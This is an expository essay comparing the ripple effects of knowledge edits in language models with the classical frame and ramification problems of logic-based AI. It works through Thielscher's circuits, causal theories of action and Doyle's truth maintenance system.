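# Ripple effects of knowledge edits in language models and the classical ramification problem

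## Edits, actions and their indirect effects

A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and picks up many facts in the process. Some of these are wrong, and others go out of date. Retraining a model every time a footballer changes clubs would be too expensive, so researchers have turned to model editing, a family of techniques that aim to change individual facts after training and leave the rest alone. But facts depend on one another. If a footballer joins a club in a different league, and the edited model's output gives his new club but his old league, the model is inconsistent.

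Researchers in logic-based artificial intelligence, which represents knowledge as formulae and derives conclusions from them by proof, met a similar difficulty decades earlier. They found it hard to make an action's indirect effects follow from a description of its direct ones, and called this the ramification problem. Researchers in both fields want a change to produce its consequences and leave everything else as it was. Whether language models and logic-based systems fail at this for the same reasons depends on how each stores facts and what happens when one fact changes.

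### One changed fact

Editing researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). An edit is an intervention meant to add or change one triple in a trained model. Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in 2023, so a model trained before then needs a new object in that triple. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use this transfer to show how a single edit affects other facts. Messi's league changes along with his club, and his country of residence probably does too, but his birthplace stays the same.

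Cohen and colleagues call the set of further changes the ripple effect and define it formally. Let K be the set of triples that represent a model's knowledge, and let δ be an edit that replaces (e, r, o) with (e, r, o′). The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete in K to reflect the world after the edit, and the number of these triples is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, since the Colosseum would change country and the city would presumably change language. Giving the singer Prince another sibling has a smaller effect. Some edits, including this one, add a fact without replacing one, since Prince's existing siblings remain.

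The other half of the requirement is locality, the degree to which an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) covers both halves with one condition, that the edited model's prediction for an input should differ from the original only if one of the revised facts influences that input. Almost all the difficulty of editing lies in determining what a revised fact influences, and for some years the usual tests did not address this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the three properties that researchers have traditionally measured: success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases of it, and locality on unrelated prompts. A model could pass all three tests and still place Messi in the French league, because a question about his league is neither a paraphrase of the edit nor unrelated to it.

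### Where a language model keeps its facts

A language model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. The list for a given token after a given layer is a hidden state, and it holds what the model has computed there so far. Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps. First, attention moves information between tokens, so that in "Messi plays for" the hidden state at "for" can take up information from "Messi". Then a feed-forward block (many papers write MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible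 next token. The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. A model commonly has billions of them, and they stay fixed while people use it.

Training sets the weights using gradients. The gradient measures how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the model's error on a given piece of text, and a training step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a small set of new examples after the main training. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, reduces the number of parameters trained by freezing the original matrices and training only a correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

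Weight editing is any edit made by changing a model's parameters, including fine-tuning on a new fact, with or without LoRA. More targeted methods compute a change to particular feed-forward blocks. They rely on interpreting such a block as a key-value memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the hidden state and the second supplies a vector to add when a pattern is present. In *EvoEdit* (2025), the key encodes the subject and relation of a triple and the value encodes its object, so an edit gives an existing key a new value. If the model stores Messi's league under a different key from his club, replacing the value for his club leaves the old league in place.

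Researchers disagree about how literally to take this picture. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that a network doesn't keep a fact in any particular place, and that what looks like retrieval is a computation spread over the whole model. A fact stored in one place would be easy to overwrite in isolation, whereas a change to widely shared parameters is likely to affect other facts, though not necessarily the ones that ought to change.

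In-context editing leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The user adds a sentence such as "Messi now plays for Inter Miami" to the prompt, and the attention mechanism lets the model use it when processing the text that follows. The edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt.

### Actions and the frame problem

The formal study of action in AI goes back to *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969), which set out the situation calculus, a logical language for describing situations and the actions that lead from one to the next. An action is an event that an agent brings about. A fluent is a statement about the world whose truth can change over time, such as "the lamp is on", and a state determines whether each fluent is true. A domain constraint is a formula that must be true in every possible state. In the football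 example, "Messi plays for Inter Miami" is a fluent, the transfer is an action, and the rule that a player plays in his club's league is a domain constraint.

Describing an action's effect in every possible state quickly becomes impractical. In *Reasoning about Action and Change*, Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) give the example of ten light bulbs, which have 1,024 on-off combinations even though flipping one switch affects only one bulb. Ideally, we would describe only the change to that bulb and assume the others stay as they are, but classical logic does not allow this. The technical version of the frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact.

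The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the frame problem with two rules. After one paints an object a colour, the object has that colour; after one moves an object to a place, the object is in that place. Suppose that object A is red and in the house, and that someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. The two rules imply that A is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they do not rule out that moving A changed its colour. The obvious repair is to add frame axioms, which state that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. But most actions do not affect most properties, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

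People seem instead to assume by default that an action does not change a given property unless there is evidence that it does. This default is called the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it directly because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a formula never removes a conclusion. Conclusions based on inertia sometimes have to be withdrawn. For instance, we may conclude that an object kept its color when it was moved, then learn that someone moved it into a pot of paint. Logicians therefore developed non-monotonic systems, and many of the early ones selected the course of events with the fewest abnormal changes.

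That policy failed on a small example, the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at a living person. In the intended outcome, the person dies. In another, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain that each outcome contains an abnormal change that the other lacks, so minimising abnormality gives no reason to prefer the intended one.

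The logician Raymond Reiter avoided this problem in 1991 by writing a single axiom for each fluent that covers all actions. For colour, the axiom would be roughly that an object is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. Moving a blue object does not paint it another colour, so it stays blue. The number of axioms now grows only with the number of fluents, but whoever writes the axioms must know every way each fluent can change. Because such solutions exist, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", although philosophers went on to use the name for a broader puzzle about relevance.

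### Ramification, and its likeness to the ripple effect

The ramification problem is how to derive the indirect effects of an action without listing them in the description of the action. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, flipping a switch turns on a bulb, the bulb lights the room, and a person can now read there. Nobody would want to write "reading is now possible" into the description of the switch, since it follows from a general law about lit rooms. Inertia makes this harder than it sounds. Applied to every fluent alike, it would keep the room dark. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, accordingly asks for a weaker law of persistence, along with some way to block the unintuitive changes that general laws would otherwise suggest. (The related qualification problem is how to state the conditions under which an action has its normal effect without listing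 everything that could prevent it, such as a war that has cut the power line.)

Model editing raises a similar problem. The edit for the transfer specifies only the club, a general rule about clubs and leagues should supply the new league, and something like inertia should preserve the birthplace. Yet a literature search up to December 2026 found no author who compares model editing with the frame problem or the ramification problem by name. Editing researchers instead draw on belief revision, the theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, hold that editing is essentially belief revision.

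A few works come close to connecting the two fields. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, cite McCarthy and Hayes in the same paragraph as studies of ripple effects, as part of a longer history of selective revision, but do not develop the connection. *ProRAC* (2025) relates the errors of language models to the frame, ramification and qualification problems by name, but these errors arise when an unedited model reasons about actions described in a prompt. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) proves that a method of updating a knowledge graph solves the ramification problem, on the explicit condition that the input includes no list of indirect effects or causal rules. However, a knowledge graph stores its facts as separate, readable statements, which a language model does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of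 Philosophy credits Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) with arguments that the frame problem also arises in neural networks, but these predate model editing. The detailed parallels between the two fields are therefore an interpretation, and they need testing case by case.

### What would count as the same reason

A logical theory in which the room stays dark and a model that still places Messi in France make the same kind of mistake. We can infer little about the cause from this alone, because a change can go wrong at several points.

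Evaluating an edit requires deciding which other facts should change. If an edit gives Messi a new club, his new league follows from the league that the club belongs to. His new country of residence is only a good guess, and Cohen and colleagues write that it "might" change. Hase and colleagues point out that if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and there is no agreed way to choose. *EVEDIT* (2024) handles such cases with a "deduction anchor", a set of existing facts that the editor assumes remain true. If the anchor includes Trudeau's nationality, Obama becomes Canadian. A bare triple also doesn't indicate whether the edit corrects a mistake or records a change in the world. The consequences differ, because after a real transfer it remains true that Messi once played in Paris.

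In a logical theory, a person has written down how facts depend on one another, as a domain constraint or as part of an axiom, and anyone can inspect it. An edit request contains only the new triple, so any link between club and league has to come from the model's weights or from the computation that produces an answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, draw a similar contrast for the notes that an AI agent keeps about its user. Older symbolic systems for withdrawing unsupported beliefs were given the dependencies, whereas their program has to recover them from past conversations. It first picks out pairs of notes that look connected, for instance because they concern the same event or because one was inferred from the other, and then checks whether one note in each pair would still hold if the other failed. For example, a user's flight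 on Friday afternoon removes the reason for believing the note that a three o'clock meeting is feasible, even though it does not contradict that note.

Finally, some mechanism has to work out the consequences of the change and leave everything else as it was. In a logical theory, a proof procedure does this, with inertia built into the axioms. In weight editing, a few gradient steps or a computed change to a matrix have to do it, and Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect these to amount to rational revision. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and later training on human judgements uses a fixed set of labels, so neither requires a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. Hase and colleagues note, however, that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, which may reflect a limited ability to revise beliefs rationally.

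Deciding which facts should change is a problem of specification, while recording how facts depend on each other and carrying out the change are problems of implementation. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a test expects Messi's residence to change and the model keeps him in France, the fault may lie with the test. If the model keeps him in the French league even though it gives the correct league for Inter Miami, the fault lies with the edit or the model. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues treat the technical frame problem as one of implementation, because it comes from how one encodes actions and would arise whatever fluents one chose. Editing has both kinds of problem. The two fields fail for the same structural reason only if they go wrong at the same point and from a cause that a remedy known in one field would also remove in the other.

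## Two switches and a lamp: indirect effects in logic-based AI

Thielscher uses an electric circuit to show why a general law is not enough to derive an action's indirect effects. The circuit has a battery, a lamp and two switches, and the lamp is on exactly when both switches are closed. At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. If someone closes switch 1, we expect the lamp to light and switch 2 to stay closed.

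Here, sw1 means "switch 1 is closed", sw2 means "switch 2 is closed", light means "the lamp is on", and ¬ means "not". The starting state is {¬sw1, sw2, ¬light}. The domain constraint is sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light, where ∧ means "and" and ≡ means that the two sides always have the same truth value.

### One action and two repairs

Thielscher describes actions in the style of STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. Lin (2011) explains in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* that a STRIPS description gives the condition under which an action is possible, a list of what the action makes true and a list of what it makes false. Thielscher's version is an action law with a condition C and an effect E, which assign truth values to the same fluents. The law applies in any state S that contains C and replaces C with E, so the resulting state is (S \ C) ∪ E. All other fluents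 keep their values, so inertia needs no separate axioms.

Closing switch 1 replaces ¬sw1 with sw1 and gives {sw1, sw2, ¬light}. This violates the constraint, because both switches are now closed and the lamp is off. Two equally small repairs keep switch 1 closed, each changing one more fluent. The lamp can light, giving {sw1, sw2, light}, or switch 2 can jump open, giving {sw1, ¬sw2, ¬light}.

The constraint permits both because it is equivalent to several implications at once. One is that if both switches are closed, the lamp is on. Another is that if switch 1 is closed and the lamp is off, switch 2 is open. Both are true in every possible state, so someone who sees switch 1 closed and the lamp off can safely conclude that switch 2 is open. But the second implication does not describe what closing switch 1 does. McCain and Turner (1997) make this point generally in *Causal Theories of Action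 and Change*: a constraint of this kind rules out some states but contains no information about causes.

Inference is useful in both directions. *Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction* (Eppe, 2014) considers a smart home with a robotic wheelchair. If a person is sitting in the wheelchair and it moves, the person moves too. If the system detects that the person's location has changed, it can infer backwards that the person is sitting in the wheelchair, even though the change in location didn't put them there.

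Messi's transfer has the same structure, although neither literature draws the comparison. Suppose the constraint is that a player plays in his club's league. If we change his club to Inter Miami but leave his league as the French one, we violate the constraint. We can restore it by changing one fact, either his league or Inter Miami's. We reject the second option because we know that a transfer can change a player's league but not a club's, and the constraint doesn't contain that information.

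### From constraints to causal relationships

Thielscher supplies the missing direction in a separate influence relation, a set of pairs of fluents. A pair (f, g) means that a change in f may directly affect g. The circuit has two pairs, (sw1, light) and (sw2, light). A mechanical procedure can work out from the constraint whether a switch turns the lamp on or off, and under what conditions, so the pairs do not specify this.

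The procedure first rewrites the constraint as a set of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", so it fails only when all its alternatives are false. If a clause fails after an action, some effect of the action must have made one of the alternatives false, because the constraint was true before. Making a different alternative true would repair the clause. The procedure goes through every combination of a cause and a repair. It keeps a combination only if the influence relation has a pair leading from the cause's fluent to the repair's fluent, and it turns any remaining alternatives into conditions. The result is a set of causal relationships of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε is an effect that has occurred, ρ is a further effect and Φ is a condition.

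The circuit's constraint yields three clauses:

| Clause | Fails when | Relationships kept | Relationships rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬sw1 or ¬sw2 or light | both switches are closed and the lamp is off | sw1 causes light if sw2; sw2 causes light if sw1 | sw1 causes ¬sw2 if ¬light; sw2 causes ¬sw1 if ¬light; ¬light causes ¬sw1 if sw2; ¬light causes ¬sw2 if sw1 |
| sw1 or ¬light | switch 1 is open and the lamp is on | ¬sw1 causes ¬light | light causes sw1 |
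| sw2 or ¬light | switch 2 is open and the lamp is on | ¬sw2 causes ¬light | light causes sw2 |

Four of the ten candidates remain. The rule that makes the second switch jump, "sw1 causes ¬sw2 if ¬light", is not among them because the influence relation does not contain (sw1, sw2).

To predict the result of an action, the program first applies the action law, which gives a provisional state. It then tracks the current state and the set of effects so far. A causal relationship applies if its cause is among those effects, its condition is true in the current state and its further effect is not yet true. Applying the relationship updates both the state and the set of effects. The program continues until the state satisfies every constraint. Thielscher calls this final state a successor state.

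After someone closes switch 1, the state is {sw1, sw2, ¬light} and the set of effects is {sw1}. Only the causal relationship "sw1 causes light if sw2" applies, and it changes the state to {sw1, sw2, light} and the effects to {sw1, light}. The constraint is now true and no other relationship applies, so this is the only successor. Inertia is as strict as before, since nothing changes unless a law or a causal relationship changes it.

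Longer chains of effects work the same way, which raises the question of where a single step should end. In Thielscher's example, flipping a switch darkens a room, someone walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. He suggests, as an informal guide, that one step should cover whatever happens before anyone can act again, for instance by catching the chair.

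### Why the history of effects matters

Thielscher keeps the second record because the state shows which fluents are true but not which ones have just changed. His example is a pair of switches linked by a spring so that they cannot both be closed. This constraint yields two causal relationships: closing switch 1 opens switch 2, and closing switch 2 opens switch 1. If switch 2 is closed and someone closes switch 1, the provisional state has both switches closed, and switch 2 should spring open. If switch 1 was closed first and someone then closed switch 2, the provisional state is the same, but switch 1 should open. A program therefore needs the set of effects to distinguish the cases. The set contains sw1 in the first case and sw2 in the second, so only the right relationship applies.

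In Judea Pearl's causal networks, one can reset the value of a node and recompute the nodes that depend on it. Thielscher notes that such a network, if its nodes can only be true or false, resembles his influence relation. But these networks cannot contain cycles, so they cannot represent two switches that affect each other through a spring.

A constraint can also show that an action is impossible. In a variant of the Yale shooting problem, the target is a turkey, and the constraint is that a walking turkey is alive. The influence relation has one pair, from alive to walking, and it yields one causal relationship, which is that a turkey stops walking when it dies. If someone shoots a walking turkey, the provisional state contains a dead turkey that is still walking. The causal relationship corrects this state, and the turkey stops walking as a ramification of the shot.

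Now suppose the turkey is already dead and someone tries to entice it to walk. The provisional state is again a dead, walking turkey. This time the turkey's death is not an effect of the action, so the relationship does not apply and there is no successor state. Thielscher takes this to mean that the action is impossible. Being alive is then a derived qualification, a precondition for enticing the turkey that no one had to write down. The same constraint produces an indirect effect in one case and a precondition in the other, and the direction of influence determines which occurs.

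The influence relation need not follow physics. In one example, either of two switches can turn on a lamp, and an action is described only as "turn on the light". The logician Erik Sandewall argued that a program should conclude that one switch or the other has closed. Thielscher gets this result by adding pairs that lead from the lamp to each switch, though he concedes that not everyone will share the intuition. Like the hand-written lists of dependent facts in one editing benchmark, the relation records a person's decision about which changes should follow from which.

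### What the causal relationships save

One could avoid all this by writing the indirect effects into the action laws. For the lamp, this would take one law for closing switch 1 when switch 2 is closed and another for when it is open. Thielscher objects that the number of laws grows too fast. Suppose n sub-circuits share one switch, and each also has its own switch and lamp. Each law for toggling the shared switch has to specify the positions of all n+1 switches, so 2^(n+1) laws are needed. With causal relationships, four per sub-circuit are enough, or 4n in total. Ten sub-circuits therefore need 2,048 laws or 40 relationships, and twenty need 2,097,152 laws or 80 relationships. Toggling the shared switch never requires applying more than n relationships.

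The exponential figure depends on the form of the laws. In a language with conditional effects, such as the one Lin uses, a few statements per lamp are enough, for example that closing the shared switch lights the lamp if the lamp's own switch is closed. Thielscher's second objection, that a new constraint may require revising every existing action law, applies whatever form the laws take. With causal relationships, a new constraint only requires adding more relationships, and the old ones stay unchanged.

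His own method also has a bad worst case, because rewriting a complicated constraint can produce exponentially many clauses. He expects this to be rare in large domains, where each constraint usually concerns only a few fluents. If constraints have a fixed maximum size, the number of relationships grows in proportion to the number of fluents.

### Minimal change and sorting the fluents

Ginsberg and Smith proposed an earlier solution in 1988. Their possible worlds approach accepts a new state if it contains the direct effects, satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to the old state. This policy of minimal change rejects a state only if another state that meets the first two conditions changes only some of the same fluents. In the circuit, one repair changes switch 1 and the lamp, and the other changes both switches. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the policy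 accepts both repairs. Ginsberg and Smith knew that their approach could produce such unwanted changes but offered no remedy. Winslett, who developed a related approach in the same year, suggested informally that a program might prefer changes in some fluents to changes in others.

Ginsberg and Smith also gave the ramification problem its name. Many writers credit the problem to Finger's 1987 Stanford doctoral thesis, which inspired the name, but Thielscher corrects this in a footnote. Finger used "ramifications" to mean the logical consequences of a goal, and showed how a planner could use them to narrow its search. The thesis was not about deriving the indirect effects of actions.

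In 1990, Lifschitz formalized the idea of a preference by sorting fluents into two groups. Inertia applies only to one group, the frame fluents, whose values determine the rest. Later versions apply inertia to every fluent but prefer changes in a secondary group to changes in a primary one. If the switches are primary and the lamp is secondary, these versions correctly predict that the lamp lights and switch 2 stays closed.

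Thielscher's counterexample is a larger circuit in which switch 2 belongs in both groups. Switch 1 now has two positions. In the upper position, it feeds the lamp if switch 2 is closed. In the lower position, it feeds a relay if switch 3 is closed, and an active relay pulls switch 2 open. At the start, switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed and switch 3 is open. If someone closes switch 3, the relay should activate and open switch 2. But if all the switches are primary, switch 1 could instead flip up by itself, which keeps the relay off and lights the lamp. This outcome ranks equally with the expected one because each changes one primary fluent besides switch 3.

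Switch 2 should be primary relative to the lamp and secondary relative to the relay. A third group of fluents would solve this case, but Thielscher argues that larger domains would need more and more groups, and that assigning fluents to them would require the same analysis of indirect effects that the method was meant to replace. The influence relation handles the case easily because it is local. Switch 2 appears in it once as something that affects the lamp and once as something that the relay affects.

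### Causal rules in Lin and in McCain and Turner

Two proposals from 1995 built the direction of causation into the logic itself. Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, introduced a predicate, Caused, that distinguishes a fluent being true from something causing it to be true. For the circuit, as Thielscher presents it, a rule would be that if switch 2 is closed and something causes switch 1 to be closed, then something causes the lamp to be on. A fluent keeps its old value unless something causes it to have a value, and the theory assumes that nothing is caused beyond what the rules imply. Reading the rule backwards does not make switch 2 jump, because the lamp being off does not cause anything.

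McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, define the possible next states with a fixpoint condition. Their causal rules have the form Φ ⇒ Ψ and work only from left to right. They test a candidate state by taking the fluent values it shares with the old state, adding the action's direct effects, and deriving everything that follows by the causal rules. The candidate is a possible next state only if the result is exactly the candidate.

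The circuit has three rules: sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light, ¬sw1 ⇒ ¬light and ¬sw2 ⇒ ¬light. In the candidate where the lamp lights, only sw2 is unchanged. Adding the direct effect sw1 lets us derive light, which reproduces the candidate. In the candidate where switch 2 opens, only ¬light is unchanged. No rule derives ¬sw2 from ¬light and sw1, so this candidate fails. Leaving the lamp off with both switches closed also fails, because the rules then imply that it is on. McCain and Turner's condition therefore requires a cause for each change, and it also guarantees that change is minimal.

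Thielscher proves that his method finds every state that McCain and Turner's does, as long as no rule has an "or" in its conclusion. He uses another circuit to show that their method misses some states that his finds. Closing switch 1 now feeds both the lamp and a relay that opens switch 2, and a detector stays on once it has registered light. Switch 2 ends up open, so the lamp must end up off. But the lamp may flash before the relay acts, and the detector may register the flash. Thielscher's procedure gives both outcomes, depending on the order in which it applies the relationships. Minimal change permits only the outcome in which the detector stays off, because that outcome changes strictly fewer fluents. He concludes that a program should rule out changes without causes, which is not always the same as minimising change.

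Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, accept the example but attribute the uncertainty to missing information about how quickly the relay, lamp and detector respond. A defender of minimal change could therefore argue that the description of the circuit is incomplete. Even so, a program given only that description cannot justifiably infer that the detector stayed off.

Thielscher's second objection to McCain and Turner's rules involves a turkey and a trapdoor. If someone opens the trapdoor under the turkey, the turkey dies. But the turkey is alert and will not walk onto an open trapdoor, so enticing it there should be impossible. The rule "on the trapdoor ∧ trapdoor open ⇒ dead" doesn't distinguish which condition came about last, so it implies that the turkey dies in both cases. Thielscher's method needs only an influence pair from the trapdoor to the turkey's being alive, and none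 from the turkey's position. He acknowledges that Lin's rules can make the same distinction. He still objects that both proposals require every causal rule to be written by hand, whereas a short influence relation would generate them.

Lin's later system still takes hand-written causal rules, but it works out their consequences in advance. For each action, it compiles the rules into formulas that give each fluent's value after the action in terms of the values before it. One of the rules is that if a package is in a truck and the truck is at a location, the package is at that location. A rule linking footballers, clubs and leagues would have the same form. Lin's reason for the project is that, before researchers began to represent causes explicitly, solutions to the ramification problem needed too much computation for practical use.

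None of these methods covers every case. Vo and Foo describe a circuit in which closing one switch makes two relays alternately open and close another switch in an endless cycle. The methods of Lin, McCain and Turner, and Thielscher all fail on it. Thielscher's procedure would presumably never reach a consistent state, which by his own criterion would suggest that nobody can close the switch. Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, found that the main causal approaches also fail when an action's effects are both indirect and uncertain. They propose a weaker dependence relation, which allows a fluent to change without forcing it to.

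Lin's best-known example, a suitcase that springs open when both its latches are up, is also a problem because it is unclear how a robot would close it. McCain and Turner answer that nobody can close the suitcase while both latches are up without also moving a latch at the same time. Vo and Foo reply that someone could hold it shut, and that a theory should be able to represent an action whose direct effect is to keep things as they are.

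### Stated facts and derived facts

All these causal methods require a person to supply information about direction. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (July 2026) appears to do without it. It divides a knowledge base into a fixed set of general axioms and a changing set of stated facts. An action deletes some facts and inserts others, and a reasoning program derives whatever follows from the new set. An indirect effect is a consequence that was not there before. In one example, a person has clearance to enter a laboratory exactly when they have training and a pass. No action grants clearance directly, but the program derives it once someone has both and stops deriving it when they lose either.

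The theorem guarantees that stated facts persist unless an action deletes them, and that nothing else changes unless a stated fact changes first. A derived fact disappears only if the action deletes at least one fact from every justification for it (a justification is a minimal set of stated facts from which the derived fact follows). If the new facts contradict the axioms, the reasoner detects the inconsistency but does not try to repair it.

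The method gives the right answer for Thielscher's first circuit if we state the positions of the switches and leave the lamp to be derived. Closing switch 1 changes one stated fact, and it then follows that the lamp is on. Switch 2 stays closed because its position is a stated fact that no action has deleted. The constraint is still symmetrical, so the direction of the effect, from switches to lamp, must come from our choice of which facts to state. If the knowledge base also stated that the lamp was off, closing switch 1 would produce a contradiction.

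This decision closely resembles Lifschitz's sorting of fluents, with stated facts as the frame fluents and derived facts as the rest, so it has trouble with the same cases. In the relay circuit, the position of switch 2 has to be a stated fact because people can move the switch by hand. When someone closes switch 3, the reasoner derives that the relay is active and that switch 2 is open, which contradicts the stated fact that it is closed. The spring-linked switches also lead to a contradiction. Avoiding these contradictions would require stating in each action's description that it opens the other switch, which brings back the ramification problem.

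The turkey example is harder still. If the knowledge base states that the turkey is walking, it follows that the turkey is alive. An action that only deletes "the turkey is alive" then has no effect, because the reasoner derives it again. An action that inserts "the turkey is not alive" produces a contradiction, and so does enticing a dead turkey to walk. The reasoner has no way to distinguish the shooting, which should also stop the turkey from walking, from the enticing, which should be impossible.

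*Alternating Abduction and Planning* acknowledges these limits. It proves that an action cannot remove a derived fact by naming it, and it excludes from its theorem the choice between ways of repairing a contradiction. If two classes cannot overlap and an action places an object from one class in the other, the program could remove the object from its old class or refuse the action. The axioms allow either, so the program's author has to choose. The theorem therefore solves the ramification problem only for facts that follow from definitions and general rules, not for stated facts that constrain one another.

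A database of footballers could meet its conditions by storing each player's club and each club's league, and deriving the player's league from the two. A transfer would then need only one change. A language model learns from text in which writers state all three facts, often in the same article, and nothing in the text marks the player's league as derived. Even if a model stored facts as separate statements, it could have learned Messi's league directly, and an edit to his club could leave that old statement in place.

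## Withdrawing a reason: truth maintenance and a test of language models

A program that stored Messi's league with the reason for believing it (his club and that club's league) could find and drop the old league after a transfer. Before dropping it, the program would have to check for other reasons, because a belief with two independent reasons should survive the loss of one. Jon Doyle built this check into a program he published in 1979 as a truth maintenance system and later called a reason maintenance system.

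### Nodes and justifications

Doyle's truth maintenance system works alongside a problem solver, which contains the domain knowledge and draws the conclusions. The system stores each conclusion with its reasons and works out which conclusions to accept at the moment. It treats each conclusion as a bare symbol, called a node, and marks the node IN if it accepts the conclusion or OUT if it has no good reason to accept it. "The lamp is on" and "the lamp is off" can therefore both be OUT.

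Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a justification as (I, O, c), where I is the in-list, O is the out-list and c is the node the justification supports. The justification is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. If both lists are empty, it is always valid and c is a premise. If only the out-list is empty, the justification is an ordinary inference. A non-empty out-list makes c an assumption, which the system accepts for lack of evidence against it. One could write the common-sense law of inertia this way, justifying "the object is still red" with "the object was red" on the in-list and "someone has repainted the object" on the out-list.

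A node is IN exactly when it has a valid justification and the chain of reasons behind it does not run in a circle. In the circuit with two switches, we can infer from the switches that the lamp is on, and from the lamp that switch 1 is closed. Suppose we have noted that both switches are closed, and then discover that we misread switch 1. The lamp and switch 1 could now each serve as the reason for the other. The system marks both OUT, because neither has a reason that leads back to a premise. (A justification need not follow the direction of causes.)

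For each node that is IN, the system keeps one valid justification as its current support. When the problem solver adds or removes a justification, the system follows the recorded links to the affected nodes. If a node has lost its support, the system looks for another valid justification and keeps the node IN if it finds one. Otherwise the node goes OUT, and the system moves on to the nodes that depended on it. A node going OUT can also bring others IN, because some justifications have it on their out-lists. Nodes that these links don't reach keep their marks.

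Some sets of justifications allow more than one labelling. If the only reason for A is that B is OUT, and the only reason for B is that A is OUT, either could be IN. Doyle designed the system to choose the labelling closest to the current one, which is a form of minimal change. Finding the closest labelling took too long, so the system only approximated it.

### A candidate who loses priority

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) uses a small task in which candidates A, B and C have scores of 7, 9 and 5. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. B has priority, so B is the right choice. Then someone withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice, but now because it has the highest score.

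Park and colleagues cite Doyle's system as background but do not run it on the task. One way to encode the task needs three justifications, besides the premises "B has priority" and "B has the top score":

| In-list | Out-list | Conclusion | Before the withdrawal | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has priority | (empty) | choose B | valid | invalid |
| B has priority | (empty) | someone has priority | valid | invalid |
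| B has the top score | someone has priority | choose B | invalid | valid |

At first, "choose B" is IN because of the first justification, and the third is invalid because "someone has priority" is IN. Withdrawing the priority removes a premise, so the first two justifications fail. "Someone has priority" has no other support, so it goes OUT, which makes the third justification valid. That justification now keeps "choose B" IN. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the third justification would have supported "choose A" instead, and "choose B" would have gone OUT.

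The withdrawal only removes a statement. It does not assert that B lacks priority, let alone that B is a bad choice. Park and colleagues accordingly define the correct answer as whatever follows from the original evidence E₀ without the withdrawn part R.

### Contradictions and sets of assumptions

Because the system treats nodes as bare symbols, it cannot recognise a contradiction, so the problem solver has to mark the nodes that represent one. If such a node comes IN, dependency-directed backtracking traces its support back to the underlying assumptions. It picks one that does not rest on other assumptions and defeats it by giving a new justification to a node on that assumption's out-list. For the red object, that could mean accepting that someone has repainted it. The procedure never removes a premise, so a contradiction that follows from premises alone remains.

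A puzzle in *An Assumption-based TMS*, by de Kleer (1986), shows how much calculation these records save. Three variables, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1, and each value requires a long calculation. In effect, x must differ from y and y from z. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 of these calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which always undoes the most recent choice, takes 14. De Kleer counts eight of the 14 as wasted, because they either repeat a calculation the program has already done and discarded or result from changing z after a conflict between x and y, which z does not affect. A program with dependency records avoids both mistakes and needs only six calculations, one for each value of each variable.

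De Kleer found Doyle's system too restrictive for his work on diagnosing faulty circuits. His program assumed that every component worked, predicted the measurements, and used any contradiction to narrow down which component had failed. The program had to keep several incompatible sets of predictions at once, whereas Doyle's system holds one consistent set at a time. Switching to another set requires working out how many of the old conclusions still hold, which de Kleer calls another instance of the frame problem.

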